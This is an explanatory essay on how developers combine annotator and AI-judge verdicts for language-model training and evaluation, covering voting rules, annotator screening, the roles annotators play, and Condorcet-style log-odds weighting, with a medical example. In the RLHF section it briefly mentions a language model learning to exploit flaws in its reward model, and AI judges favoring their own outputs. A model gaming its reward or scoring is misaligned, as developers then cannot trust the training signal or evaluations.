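# Should more competent annotators and AI judges get more weight when feedback is combined?

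## How feedback from many judges is combined

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn partly from judgments of their own outputs. A computer can judge some outputs, such as code, by running tests. No such test exists for a summary, a short story or medical advice, so developers ask people, and increasingly other AI models, which output is better. These judges disagree with one another, and some are better at the job than others. Developers have to combine several judgments into one before using them, which means deciding how much each should count.

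An annotator is a person who labels, rates or compares AI outputs. An AI judge is an AI model that does the same, and "judge" alone refers to either. Aggregation means combining several judgments of the same item into one label, score or probability. A judge's weight is how much its verdict counts in the aggregation, so excluding a judge gives it zero weight. Competence here means only the probability that a judge's verdict is correct on a given kind of item, so it applies only where a correct answer exists.

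### From one comparison to a trained system

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. This makes it fluent, but it picks up the harmful and misleading parts of the text too. The main remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides into four steps. First, annotators rank or compare outputs. Second, developers combine the verdicts wherever several annotators saw the same output. Third, they use the results to build a reward model, a second model that scores outputs. Fourth, they adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring outputs.

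Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to answers from many models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. The answer from Flan-T5-XXL, a small model, was "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4's answer was Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that political positions change and the reader should check a recent source. The annotator rightly preferred GPT-4's answer, since Zuma had left office in 2018.

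Suppose five annotators had judged this pair on the scale used in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA dataset of about 40,000 comparisons. On this scale, −3 means the first answer is much better, +3 means the second is much better, and −1 and +1 mean slight preferences. Three of the annotators do not follow South African politics. They slightly prefer the short, direct answer and give −1 each. The other two know who the president is and give +2 and +3.

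There are three basic ways to combine these verdicts. A majority vote counts every vote equally and ignores how strongly anyone feels. An average score is the sum of the scores divided by five. A weighted vote also counts votes, but some judges' votes count for more. In the table, the two informed annotators each have a weight of 2 and the others have a weight of 1.

| Rule | Calculation | Winner |
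|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3 votes to 2 | First answer (Zuma) |
| Average score | (−1 − 1 − 1 + 2 + 3) / 5 = +0.4 | Second answer (Ramaphosa), narrowly |
| Weighted vote | 3 × 1 = 3 against 2 × 2 = 4 | Second answer (Ramaphosa) |

The same five verdicts thus yield different labels under different rules. In a weighted vote, each judge has a weight w and a vote v, which is −1 for the first answer and +1 for the second. The second answer wins if w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₅v₅ is above zero, and the first wins if it is below. Majority voting is the case where all the weights are equal. If the three uninformed annotators keep a weight of 1, the informed pair wins when each of them has a weight above 1.5. Under certain assumptions, theory gives a judge of competence p the weight log(p/(1−p)). Developers can also record the split, here 40% for the second answer, instead of picking a winner.

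The label then goes into the reward model. In the standard version, which Liu and colleagues set out, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a judge will prefer one answer to the other:

P(second preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₂ − r₁))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scoring to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. A label from the weighted vote therefore raises the Ramaphosa answer's score relative to the Zuma answer's, while a label from the majority vote lowers it and trains the reward model to score brief, confident, wrong answers slightly higher.

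In the last step, the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to where it started, because otherwise it may learn to produce outputs that exploit flaws in the reward model. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization. Others let an AI judge make the comparisons. With either change, developers still have to decide what the label should be when judges disagree.

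When each comparison goes to a single annotator, which is cheaper, the reward model still combines the annotators' judgments, but in a way that is harder to see. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, mostly used single annotators to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Their contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, yet the reward model had to fit one set of scores to all of them. Where contractors disagreed on similar prompts, the more common view had more influence on those scores.

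### Panels of AI judges

Developers also need judgments to evaluate finished systems, and AI judges have quickly become more common in this role. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) compared papers on language-model benchmarks from the first eight months of 2024 and of 2026. The share that used a language model for scoring rose from 25.8% to 40.3%, while the share in which people judged outputs directly fell from 9.8% to 4.7%.

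A single AI judge has biases, such as a tendency to favor its own outputs. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed a panel of judges who score each output without seeing one another's scores, which are then combined by a voting rule. Their panel had three small models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). They used the majority vote for "correct" or "incorrect" verdicts and the average for scores from 1 to 5, because with scores, three judges often produced no clear majority.

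On one set of factual questions, the panel's agreement with human annotators reached 0.763 on Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. GPT-4 alone, a far more expensive judge, reached 0.627. But on another set, Haiku alone scored 0.873 and the panel 0.867, so adding two weaker judges to Haiku did not improve agreement. All these models are now several generations old, but the design is still used.

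Most panels since then have given their judges equal weight. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), which tests whether answers stick to a supplied document, averages the scores of several judge models, which it calls essential when the judges are also among the systems being tested. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) gives its two judges, GPT-6.1-Sol and Seed-2.1-Turbo, 50% of the score each. *GPBam* (2026), a German public-law exam for AI systems, uses the median (middle) of three judges' scores so that one unusually harsh or generous judge can't change the result much.

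The choice between median and average can change the combined score. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, recalculated 168,383 three-judge scores using the average instead of the median. On the two parts of the test that required the most professional judgment, more than half of the scores changed by more than 0.05. The two methods differ because an average gives a judge with an extreme opinion more influence than one with a mild opinion, and a median does not. For yes-or-no verdicts from an odd number of judges, for example, the median is the majority vote.

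A few designs explicitly weight their AI judges. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) trains separate models to predict how reliable each judge will be on each text. It selects the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, giving more weight to those predicted to be more reliable. The same judge can therefore strongly influence the score for one text and be left out for another.

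### Weights by other names

Explicit weights of that kind are still uncommon, but judges often have unequal influence because developers have many ways to produce it without writing down a weight.

The bluntest way to give more competent judges more weight is to screen others out. OpenAI used a test to choose the roughly 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and looked for at least 75% agreement with its own researchers on which outputs were sensitive and which were better. The cutoff was soft, but candidates who fell well short of it were likely to be excluded, giving them zero weight in the combined feedback.

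Screening raters can change the verdicts even when the criterion looks neutral. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied people who had rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and identified those who often gave very different ratings to similar prompts. Dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. A developer who screened for consistency would therefore also have obtained a stricter standard of harm, perhaps without noticing. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the stricter data would train a better reward model.

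Developers can also discard individual verdicts after collecting them. Wang and colleagues collected three to five verdicts on each comparison, kept the three that agreed most closely, averaged them and rounded the result. For the five verdicts on the South African president, this method would keep the three scores of −1, which agree perfectly, and discard the +2 and the +3, giving zero weight to the two people who knew the answer. The final label would be −1, in favor of Jacob Zuma.

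The rule has a sensible purpose, since a careless annotator will often disagree with the others. If the remaining three verdicts are still too far apart, the whole item is discarded. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the dataset from which Wang and colleagues took the procedure, gives the example of verdicts of −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three are −1, 2 and 3, but they span four points and the limit is two, so the item is discarded. The earlier dataset lost about 10% of its tasks this way. Reported agreement among annotators is high in both datasets after the filtering, but deleting dissent raises agreement whether or not the remaining verdicts are correct. Better evidence for the recipe is that reward models trained on the newer data beat earlier ones by around ten percentage points on two benchmarks, although we can't tell from that result how much the outlier rule contributed.

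A person's influence also grows with the number of items they label. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes an early Anthropic project that treated every comparison as "of equal weight". Roughly 20 prolific workers supplied about 80% of the data, an average of about 4% each, so they had much more influence than the other workers. The researchers spot-checked the prolific workers' writing, guessing that good writers would be good judges, and kept working with those who did well, in effect using a rough test of skill to decide who would have more influence.

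Sending hard items to specialists does the same thing more deliberately. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science questions, work experience as a software engineer for programming questions, and fluency for questions in other languages. Specialist pools labeled 54% of the dataset. In the programming part, people without the required experience had a weight of zero, which few readers will find objectionable. Liu and colleagues describe statistical methods that go further and choose the most informative annotator to ask for each question.

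With AI judges, the equivalent decision is which models to put on the panel, and the most accurate models don't necessarily make the most accurate panel. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared every possible panel of five and of seven from a pool of models, on four datasets. In all eight cases, some other panel was more accurate than the panel of top scorers and also had more varied errors. Finding one took at most two swaps, which replaced models ranked between 1st and 6th in individual accuracy with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. The gain in accuracy was small, between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points, and it was possible because the strong judges had largely duplicated one another.

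### The dispute over weighting by skill

Developers already give some judges more weight than others, often because those judges are more skilled. People disagree about when greater competence should earn a judge more weight, and whether anyone can be trusted to set that weight.

Giving more competent judges more weight is appealing because it could reduce errors. In the running example, two people knew the answer, but the three who didn't outvoted them because every vote counted equally. Liu and colleagues warn that a reward model can end up biased if it ignores differences in annotators' expertise, attention and values.

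But the example stipulates who knew what, whereas in practice someone has to measure skill and may get it wrong. The outlier rule treats agreement as a sign of quality, and in the example it removed the people it should have kept. A measurement can also be biased. A test of agreement with OpenAI's researchers selects people who judge as those researchers do, who may or may not judge well. Whoever writes the test, or chooses the answers that count as correct, has some control over every verdict that follows.

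Even accurate measurements of judges' competence may not make weighting much more useful. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine AI judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, made so many of the same mistakes that they provided about as much information as two independent judges. Weighting them by accuracy, even when the correct answers were used to set the weights, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to these shared mistakes.

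Researchers also disagree about whether skill is the right basis for weighting feedback. The answer depends on the annotators' role, and Coyne points out that they might be standing in for the developer, supplying evidence, or representing the public. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when text mainly affects a minority group, developers may want annotators from that group to be "weighted more heavily". Those annotators would get extra weight because the text affects their group, which a test of competence would not measure.

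## Decide what the judgments are meant to establish

Judges can be more or less competent only at a particular task, so developers need to decide what the task is before they measure anyone's skill. Coyne distinguishes three tasks, called extension, evidence and authority. Each requires different annotators and different checks, and whether more skilled judges should get more weight depends on the task.

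### Extension, evidence and authority

In extension, annotators apply the developer's standards to cases that the developer has no time to judge, so a verdict is wrong if the developer disagrees with it. The developer should therefore choose people who are likely to judge as its staff would, and check them against the staff's labels. More competent annotators deserve more weight, but competence here means only skill at reproducing the developer's opinions, so a good doctor who dislikes the developer's policy on medical advice could score badly.

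In the evidence role, an annotator's verdict gives the developer a reason to believe something, even if the developer first thought otherwise. Sometimes the verdict is evidence about a fact, such as whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a drug. For such questions, developers should prefer annotators who know the subject, and may leave others out. Agreement among annotators is a reasonable check, since people tracking the same fact should tend to converge, although they can share a mistake. Testing annotators against the developer's own labels is useful only if those labels are correct. Questions of fact are the clearest case for giving competent judges more weight, and they are where Coyne appeals to Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about when majorities are likely to be right.

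A verdict can also be evidence about what a population believes or prefers, such as whether most people in a country would find a joke offensive. For this, developers need a representative sample of that population. Someone with a minority opinion has not made a mistake, so it isn't sensible to assess annotators by whether they agree with each other or match a set of correct answers. Developers should also record the split in opinion instead of the majority answer, because the split is what they are trying to learn.

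*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes one such dataset, *Community Alignment*. Its 3,603 annotators, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, were told to rely "solely on your own opinion and personal preferences". Giving the better-informed among them more weight would make no sense, since each is the best authority on their own preferences. Pollsters weight respondents to correct a lopsided sample. If older people make up 10% of the annotators and 20% of the population, each older annotator can count double, regardless of how much they know. Coyne allows one exception for skill, since some people may be unusually good at detecting what their community thinks, and developers could give extra weight to their predictions about others.

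In the authority role, annotators settle a question instead of supplying information about it. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions bind the developer even when the developer disagrees. Crowdworkers have this authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer consents to their having it. It is natural to check whether the selection was fair and whether the developer honored the result. More competent annotators get no extra weight, because the annotators' claim to decide rests on whom they represent. Coyne does leave room for weighting votes by group membership where a small group would otherwise have no influence.

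A fair process can still produce a bad decision. *Position* (2026), which defends explicit principles over aggregated preferences, points out that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory rules. It adds that a model "aligned to aggregate preference" follows whichever preferences happened to be sampled within the annotation budget. This second point is an objection to developers who claim the public's authority for the opinions of a few dozen contractors.

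### How existing pipelines mix the roles

Coyne found all three roles in published work on training language models. InstructGPT is an example of extension, since Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences". Anthropic's early project on helpfulness and harmlessness comes closer to evidence, because its researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret those two words as they saw fit and did not remove workers for disagreeing. Coyne also puts a 2022 DeepMind project under evidence, because its annotators judged whether answers broke specific rules, such as a rule against financial advice.

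The authority role appears in "jury learning", a 2022 proposal by Gordon and colleagues. Their system learns to predict how each annotator would judge a comment, and the developer chooses which groups sit on a simulated jury and in what proportions. Gordon and colleagues justify this by saying that no classifier can satisfy everyone, so someone has to choose whose view prevails.

Coyne's survey covers a handful of prominent papers and relies mainly on how researchers described their own aims. It shows that all three roles exist, but not how common each is. Several papers fit any of the three roles because their writers took the preference data as given.

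When a pipeline mixes incompatible roles, one step can undermine the purpose of the whole process. For example, a developer might recruit annotators to learn what the public finds offensive, then remove those who disagree with the staff. Giving people less weight the more they disagree with staff labels can do the same damage less visibly, because the result shifts toward the staff's opinions but still looks like a public survey.

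Vague instructions lead annotators to answer different questions, a problem Coyne calls fragmentation. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but the instruction did not specify by whose standard. One annotator might apply company policy, another might follow their own conscience, and a third might guess what the public would say. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why annotators so often disagree, though nobody has yet measured how much of the disagreement it explains. Fragmentation is a serious problem for weighting because a method that scores annotators by agreement would mark some as incompetent when they had only answered a different question.

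The remaining failure is misattribution. A company can tell the public that experts or citizens decided how its model behaves when the company still has control, because it chooses the annotators and can overrule them. If the model then causes harm, the company appears less responsible than it is.

Judgments can sometimes serve two of these purposes at once. If a developer wants its model to be medically correct, hiring people who know medicine both extends the developer's wishes and provides evidence about what is correct. Evidence and authority can also go together. The philosopher David Estlund gives the example of a jury, whose verdict people have reason to accept both because juries tend to find the truth and because the jurors were chosen at random. Extension and authority can't be combined, because annotators the developer selected for agreeing with it don't independently represent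 anyone.

The same distinctions apply to AI judges. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, an AI judge compares outputs using a written list of principles. Coyne treats the company's choice of principles as extension, and the AI judge's verdicts as evidence about how the principles apply. In a variant, a representative group of citizens chooses the principles, and the AI judge extends that group's judgment instead of the company's. Applying the principles more reliably can justify giving an AI judge more weight, but it doesn't justify letting the judge decide what the principles should be.

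### The anonymity condition

Weighting by skill conflicts with anonymity, a standard requirement in social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences or judgments into one decision. Anonymity means that the result must stay the same if two voters swap their ballots before handing them in.

The earlier comparison about South Africa's president shows that weighting can make the result depend on who cast which ballot. With double weight for the two informed annotators, Ramaphosa beat Zuma by 4 to 3. If one informed and one uninformed annotator swap ballots, Zuma has 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and Ramaphosa has 2 + 1 = 3, so Zuma wins. Under majority voting, Zuma wins by three ballots to two both before and after the swap.

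In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) explain that anonymity rules out not only dictatorship but any voting in which some people's votes count for more. They add that developers might still have good reason to violate it, because some evaluators may be more experienced or have better ratings, and some may have influenced one another, so that their verdicts are not fully independent. The second reason doesn't depend on skill, since two excellent evaluators who copy each other still provide less information than two who work alone.

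Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether democratic norms should apply to AI feedback. Coyne's roles suggest that this depends on what the annotators are asked. Anonymity protects voters from unfair treatment, which matters when they have a right to an equal say. An annotator who checks drug doses has no such right, and giving a pharmacist's judgment more weight does not wrong her. For factual questions, anonymity only makes the developer ignore what it knows about who is reliable.

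Anonymity is also a limited protection because it applies only to people who already have a vote. A majority vote among five hand-picked doctors satisfies it, even though everyone else has a weight of zero. Developers who want the public to have equal influence therefore have to consider how they select annotators as well as how they count votes. Conitzer and colleagues mention that people affected by an AI system could delegate their right to give feedback to someone they trust, which could make influence unequal with the voters' consent. A delegate might then speak for hundreds of people without having passed any test of competence.

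### When a comparison mixes fact and value

So far the advice is to give experts more weight on facts but not on values. The obvious objection is that most comparisons involve both. An annotator who prefers one medical answer may think it more accurate, kinder, easier to read or more appropriately cautious, and their choice alone doesn't show which. If every comparison mixes fact and value, the advice can't be applied.

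Coyne responds by proposing to split the comparison into dimensions and choose annotators, instructions and a voting rule for each. Whether a dose is correct is a question of fact. Whether it is offensive to repeat a slur from a popular song depends on community standards, so that judgment calls for a representative sample. The company can choose its chatbot's tone. Even a single topic may need splitting. Who won the 2020 US presidential election is a question of fact, but Coyne leaves it to the public whether a chatbot should answer that question or decline to take a stance.

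Splitting is practical, and medical AI developers already do it. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that talk to patients, grades conversations on 102 criteria grouped into six dimensions. *ClinAlign* (2026) trains medical models with criteria drawn from clinicians' preferences. Coyne also cites experiments in which rating each aspect of an answer separately gave better results than giving one overall rating. But splitting doesn't ensure that the right people are in charge of each part. Clinicians reviewed all the criteria in *PatientAgentBench*, and their preferences were the source of those in *ClinAlign*. If some of these criteria concern values, clinicians have more influence over those values than their medical knowledge justifies.

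There is good reason to think that some do. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) studied 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether AI answers met particular criteria. Three AI models classified the criteria as factual, procedural or normative, where normative means calling for a judgment of what is good or appropriate. By majority vote, about 70% were normative. The models' individual figures ranged from 71% to 91%, so the exact share is uncertain, but all three figures were well above half. Splitting the evaluation into criteria therefore left most of the value judgments in place, and the physicians still disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

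This weakens Coyne's reply but does not defeat it. Developers can ask narrower questions, such as "Is the stated dose within the recommended range?" instead of "Is this advice appropriate?", but some value judgment will remain. Better questions may also help more than better weights. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a case had missing context or ambiguous wording. Differences in how strict physicians generally were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so adjusting the weights for strictness would change little. The physicians may still have differed in accuracy, which the 2.4% figure does not measure.

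### Doctors and patients compare two answers

Suppose a man with low-risk prostate cancer asks a chatbot whether to have surgery now or have regular checks and treatment only if the cancer grows. Surgery lowers the chance that the cancer will spread, but can cause incontinence and impotence. Answer A recommends surgery in technical language and gets the facts right. Answer B recommends regular checks in plain language, but understates the chance that the cancer will spread in the meantime.

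Three doctors and six patients compare two answers, A and B, and say which is more accurate, which is clearer and which takes the more acceptable risk. For simplicity, suppose the three doctors and one patient choose A on every question, and the other five patients choose B. With equal votes, B wins each question by 5 to 4. If each doctor's vote counts three times, A wins each by 10 to 5, and the developer can't tell from the votes alone which result to use.

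The doctors should get more weight on accuracy, because they can spot B's error and most patients can't. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians graded AI answers to medical questions, and members of the public then saw a selection of them alongside doctors' answers. People who didn't know the source rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers.

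*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with newer models. Five physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and potential harm between answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ten laypeople gave all three similarly good ratings for clarity, trustworthiness and usefulness. The groups were small and rated different qualities, so this is weaker evidence. Neither experiment can show how often the physicians were right, because their own ratings were the standard of accuracy.

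Annotators get extra weight because they know the fact in question, and a medical degree is only a rough guide to whether they do. If an answer describes incontinence after surgery as a minor inconvenience, men who have had the operation may know better than the surgeon whether that is true. Coyne makes the related point that people exposed to a harm can sometimes foresee it when outsiders can't.

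Clarity is also partly a factual question about whether patients understand the answer, but doctors are not the experts on that. According to *Effects of Physicians' Information Giving on Patient Outcomes*, a 2021 review, physicians often assume their explanations are easy to follow, yet patients commonly forget or misunderstand 40–80% of what physicians tell them. Communication specialists interviewed for *Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients* also said that misjudging a patient's understanding is a common mistake.

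The gap also appears in ratings. In *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026) asked a very small panel of experts and a group of patients to rate medical answers from 1 to 5. Reference answers written by medical experts scored 5.0 for accuracy with the expert panel, but only 2.1 for comprehensibility with patients. Doctors' replies in real online consultations scored 4.7 for comprehensibility, so doctors can write clearly when they are answering a particular person. Still, tripling the weight of doctors' ratings of clarity would favor text that is clear to doctors. If anything, competence would justify giving the patients extra weight. Asking patients to explain the advice in their own words would be a better check than anyone's rating, because people can find a text clear and still misunderstand it.

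Acceptable risk is a separate question. Doctors know more about how likely each outcome is, which is a matter of accuracy, but how much a man should mind impotence compared with a higher chance of cancer spreading is not a medical fact. The law on consent to treatment makes a similar distinction. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (official summary, The National Archives, 2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must tell patients about material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, and the court held that this significance "cannot be reduced to percentages". UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* explains that an adult of sound mind is entitled to decide which treatment to have, if any. The ruling doesn't cover chatbot training, but its reasoning applies there too, because the patient is the one who lives with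 the result.

Extra weight for doctors would also distort the answer in ways that are hard to correct. *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments*, a systematic review, found that patients were generally willing to accept more risk of side effects than physicians were. But *Preferences for Renal Cell Carcinoma Pharmacological Treatment* found the opposite for kidney cancer. In exchange for one more month of survival, oncologists would accept an extra 4.2% risk of serious side effects, and patients only 3.0%. Developers therefore can't correct the distortion by assuming that doctors are always more cautious.

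Doctors can sometimes predict what patients want. In *Evaluating the concordance of physician judgments and patient preferences on AIDS/HIV therapy*, physicians guessed which treatments patients would prefer, and their guesses closely matched actual patients' choices. If the developer wants evidence about patients' preferences, it could give weight to the predictions of a doctor who has been this accurate, but not to her own preferences. If the developer thinks patients have a right to decide, predicting their choices doesn't entitle her to a vote, however accurate she is.

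AI judges raise the same issue. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) reports that language models in medical use differ in the values they favor by default and in how much they respond to a patient's stated wishes. A developer who picks the AI judge with the best medical knowledge also gets that model's default attitude to risk, unless the developer uses the judge only to assess accuracy.

However, the dimensions in the example are not fully independent. The five patients who preferred B's attitude to risk had just read B's mistaken claim about how rarely the cancer spreads. Some might choose differently if they knew the true figure. The developer should therefore have doctors correct the facts before asking patients which risk they would rather take.

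Training may still require a single score at the end, and a simple average can hide a serious fault. When Barone and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer real patients' questions empathetically, experts rated the answers 1.5 for accuracy and patients rated them 4.85 for comprehensibility. The average is about 3.2, a middling score for answers that the experts considered badly inaccurate. Developers also can't substitute one group's ratings for the other's. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found no significant correlation between clinicians' and patients' ratings of the same AI conversations, although it tested only for correlations stronger than 0.3.

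Someone therefore has to decide how much clarity is worth a given loss of accuracy. Coyne does not settle who should decide, but notes that any single score already contains such a trade-off, and that developers can ask whether this trade-off, too, calls for their own judgment, evidence or a public decision.

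## Work out what ideal weights would gain

If a question has a correct answer and a developer knows how competent each judge is, they can calculate the best weights and how much those would improve on a majority vote. The gain is eleven percentage points for one panel of five described below, but zero for another that looks much the same.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) lists its assumptions. There are two answers, exactly one is correct, and both are equally likely in advance. The voters judge independently, each has the same probability p of being right, and the majority decides.

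If judges err independently and are all equally likely to be right, with a probability above one half, a majority vote is more likely to be right in a larger group than in a smaller one (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties). Its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. With judges who are right 60% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 64.8% of the time, of seven 71.0%, and of 101 about 98%.

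To see why, suppose two judges join a panel. They change the result only if the existing majority is ahead by one vote and both of them oppose it. A majority that narrow is right with probability p, the same as a single judge. The new judges therefore overturn a wrong majority with probability (1 − p)p² and a right one with probability p(1 − p)². The first probability is larger exactly when p is above one half.

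When most annotators get a question wrong, hiring more of them makes the combined label worse. If each judge is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 35.2% of the time, a vote of seven 29.0%, and a vote of 101 about 2%.

Real judges also differ in competence. Grofman and colleagues report that the theorem still holds for very large groups, where the majority is almost certainly right if average competence is above one half and almost certainly wrong if it is below. In small groups, the majority can be wrong more often than right even when average competence is above one half. For example, one perfect judge and two who are each right 28% of the time have an average competence of 52%, but their majority is right only 48.2% of the time.

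When judges differ in competence, enlarging the group can make its majority decisions worse. If two judges who are each right 60% of the time join one who is right 90% of the time, the majority of the three is right only 79.2% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls unequal competence the main threat to the idea that larger groups decide better. Ideal weights remove this particular threat because they can give new judges little or no influence, so adding judges never has to make the group less accurate.

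### From Bayes' rule to the log-odds weight

Bayes' rule determines how much a piece of evidence should change the odds of a claim. Of the five annotators who compared answers about South Africa's president, the two informed ones chose Ramaphosa and the other three chose Zuma. Suppose the informed annotators are right 90% of the time on such questions and the others 60%.

1. Before anyone votes, the two answers are equally likely, so the odds on Ramaphosa are 1 to 1.
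2. A judge of competence p votes for Ramaphosa with probability p if that answer is correct, and with probability 1 − p if it is wrong. Her vote therefore multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p), which is 9 for an informed annotator and 1.5 for an uninformed one.
3. If the judges' errors are independent, these factors multiply. Votes for Zuma divide the odds instead. The result is (9 × 9) / (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5) = 24, so the odds on Ramaphosa are 24 to 1, a probability of 96%.
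4. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The natural logarithm of 9 is 2.197 and that of 1.5 is 0.405, so the total is 2 × 2.197 − 3 × 0.405, or about 3.18, which is the logarithm of 24.

Each judge thus gets the weight log(p/(1 − p)), and the answer with the larger total is the more probable one. Because this method always picks the more probable answer, no other way of combining the same votes can be right more often. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Majority Voting* that the weight formula is the inverse of the one reward models use to turn a gap in scores into a probability. The total can therefore be converted to a probability too, and a total of 3.18 gives 96%.

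Several people found this result separately. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied people with the same objectives but different abilities, such as the heads of a firm's three departments. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, present a theorem that Lloyd Shapley proved in 1979, before he learned that engineers working on pattern recognition already had the mathematics. Berend and Kontorovich (2015), in *A Finite Sample Analysis of the Naive Bayes Classifier*, trace the result's roots to work on hypothesis testing from 1933.

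Shapley and Grofman's example uses the same competences as above, with two judges who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A majority vote of all five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than one of the better judges alone, but a vote with ideal weights is right 92.7% of the time. Under these weights, the two better judges decide the outcome when they agree, and the majority of the other three decides it when they don't.

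The weights of 2 and 1 from the first worked example produce the same decisions as the ideal 2.197 and 0.405, because both pairs give experts more than 1.5 times the weight of non-experts, the ratio the experts needed in that example. If the non-experts are right 60% of the time, the ideal weights exceed that ratio as long as the experts are right more than about 65% of the time. Developers can therefore sometimes use rough estimates of competence, provided they are good enough to show which groups of judges should outvote which.

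Still, the log-odds formula is the only one that is ideal for every panel. A judge's weight depends only on her own competence, so a developer can keep it when the panel changes. Her influence, however, also depends on the other judges' weights. If three judges have competences of 55%, 60% and 70%, the best judge outweighs the other two combined, so her vote always decides the result. If the weakest judge improves to 65%, the two weaker judges can together outvote the best one, and the ideal rule becomes a simple majority.

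*Aggregation of expert advice, revisited* (Kontorovich, 2024) extends the formula to cases where one answer is more likely in advance, and shows that the prior odds act like one extra judge. For example, if 90% of a chatbot's outputs are harmless, the developer adds a vote for "harmless" with a weight of 2.197 to every panel.

Kontorovich also covers judges who recognize one answer better than the other. Suppose an AI judge flags 95% of harmful outputs but also 40% of harmless ones. Its "harmful" verdict multiplies the odds of harm by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, while its "harmless" verdict multiplies the odds of harmlessness by 0.60/0.05, or 12. On the log scale, the "harmless" verdict should count nearly three times as much, a difference that a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

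For questions with K possible answers, Ai and colleagues give the ideal weight of a judge with accuracy p as log((K − 1)p/(1 − p)). The factor K − 1 appears because the judge's errors are spread over K − 1 wrong answers, so each wrong answer gets fewer mistaken votes. A judge who is right 40% of the time should get a negative weight when there are two answers but a positive one, log 2 or about 0.69, when there are four. The weight is zero when accuracy is 1/K, the same as random guessing.

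This formula assumes that a judge who errs is equally likely to pick any of the wrong answers. Ai and colleagues ensure this by randomly shuffling the answers' letter labels, so that no letter attracts more errors than another. But shuffling doesn't prevent several judges from choosing the same tempting wrong answer, in which case their errors are not independent.

### When weights change the verdict

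Suppose a panel has one expert who is right 90% of the time and four other judges who are each right 60% of the time. If the expert is right, the majority is right when at least two of the others are, which happens 82.08% of the time. If the expert is wrong, the majority is right only when at least three of the others are, which happens 47.52% of the time. A majority vote is therefore right with probability 0.9 × 0.8208 + 0.1 × 0.4752, or 78.6%.

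The expert's ideal weight is 2.197 and the other four weights total 1.622, so the expert's answer wins even when all four disagree with it. The panel is therefore right 90% of the time, as often as the expert alone.

Over 10,000 items, ideal weights would reverse 2,088 majority verdicts, correcting 1,613 wrong ones and overturning 475 right ones. This is a net gain of 1,138 correct verdicts, or 11.4 percentage points of accuracy.

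With one judge at 80% and four at 70%, the ideal weights are 1.386 for the best judge and 0.847 for each of the others. The best judge comes closest to overturning a majority with one ally against three opponents, but their combined weight is 2.234 against 2.542, so the majority still wins. Although the best judge deserves more weight, ideal weights never change the verdict here, and weighted and unweighted voting are both right 86.3% of the time.

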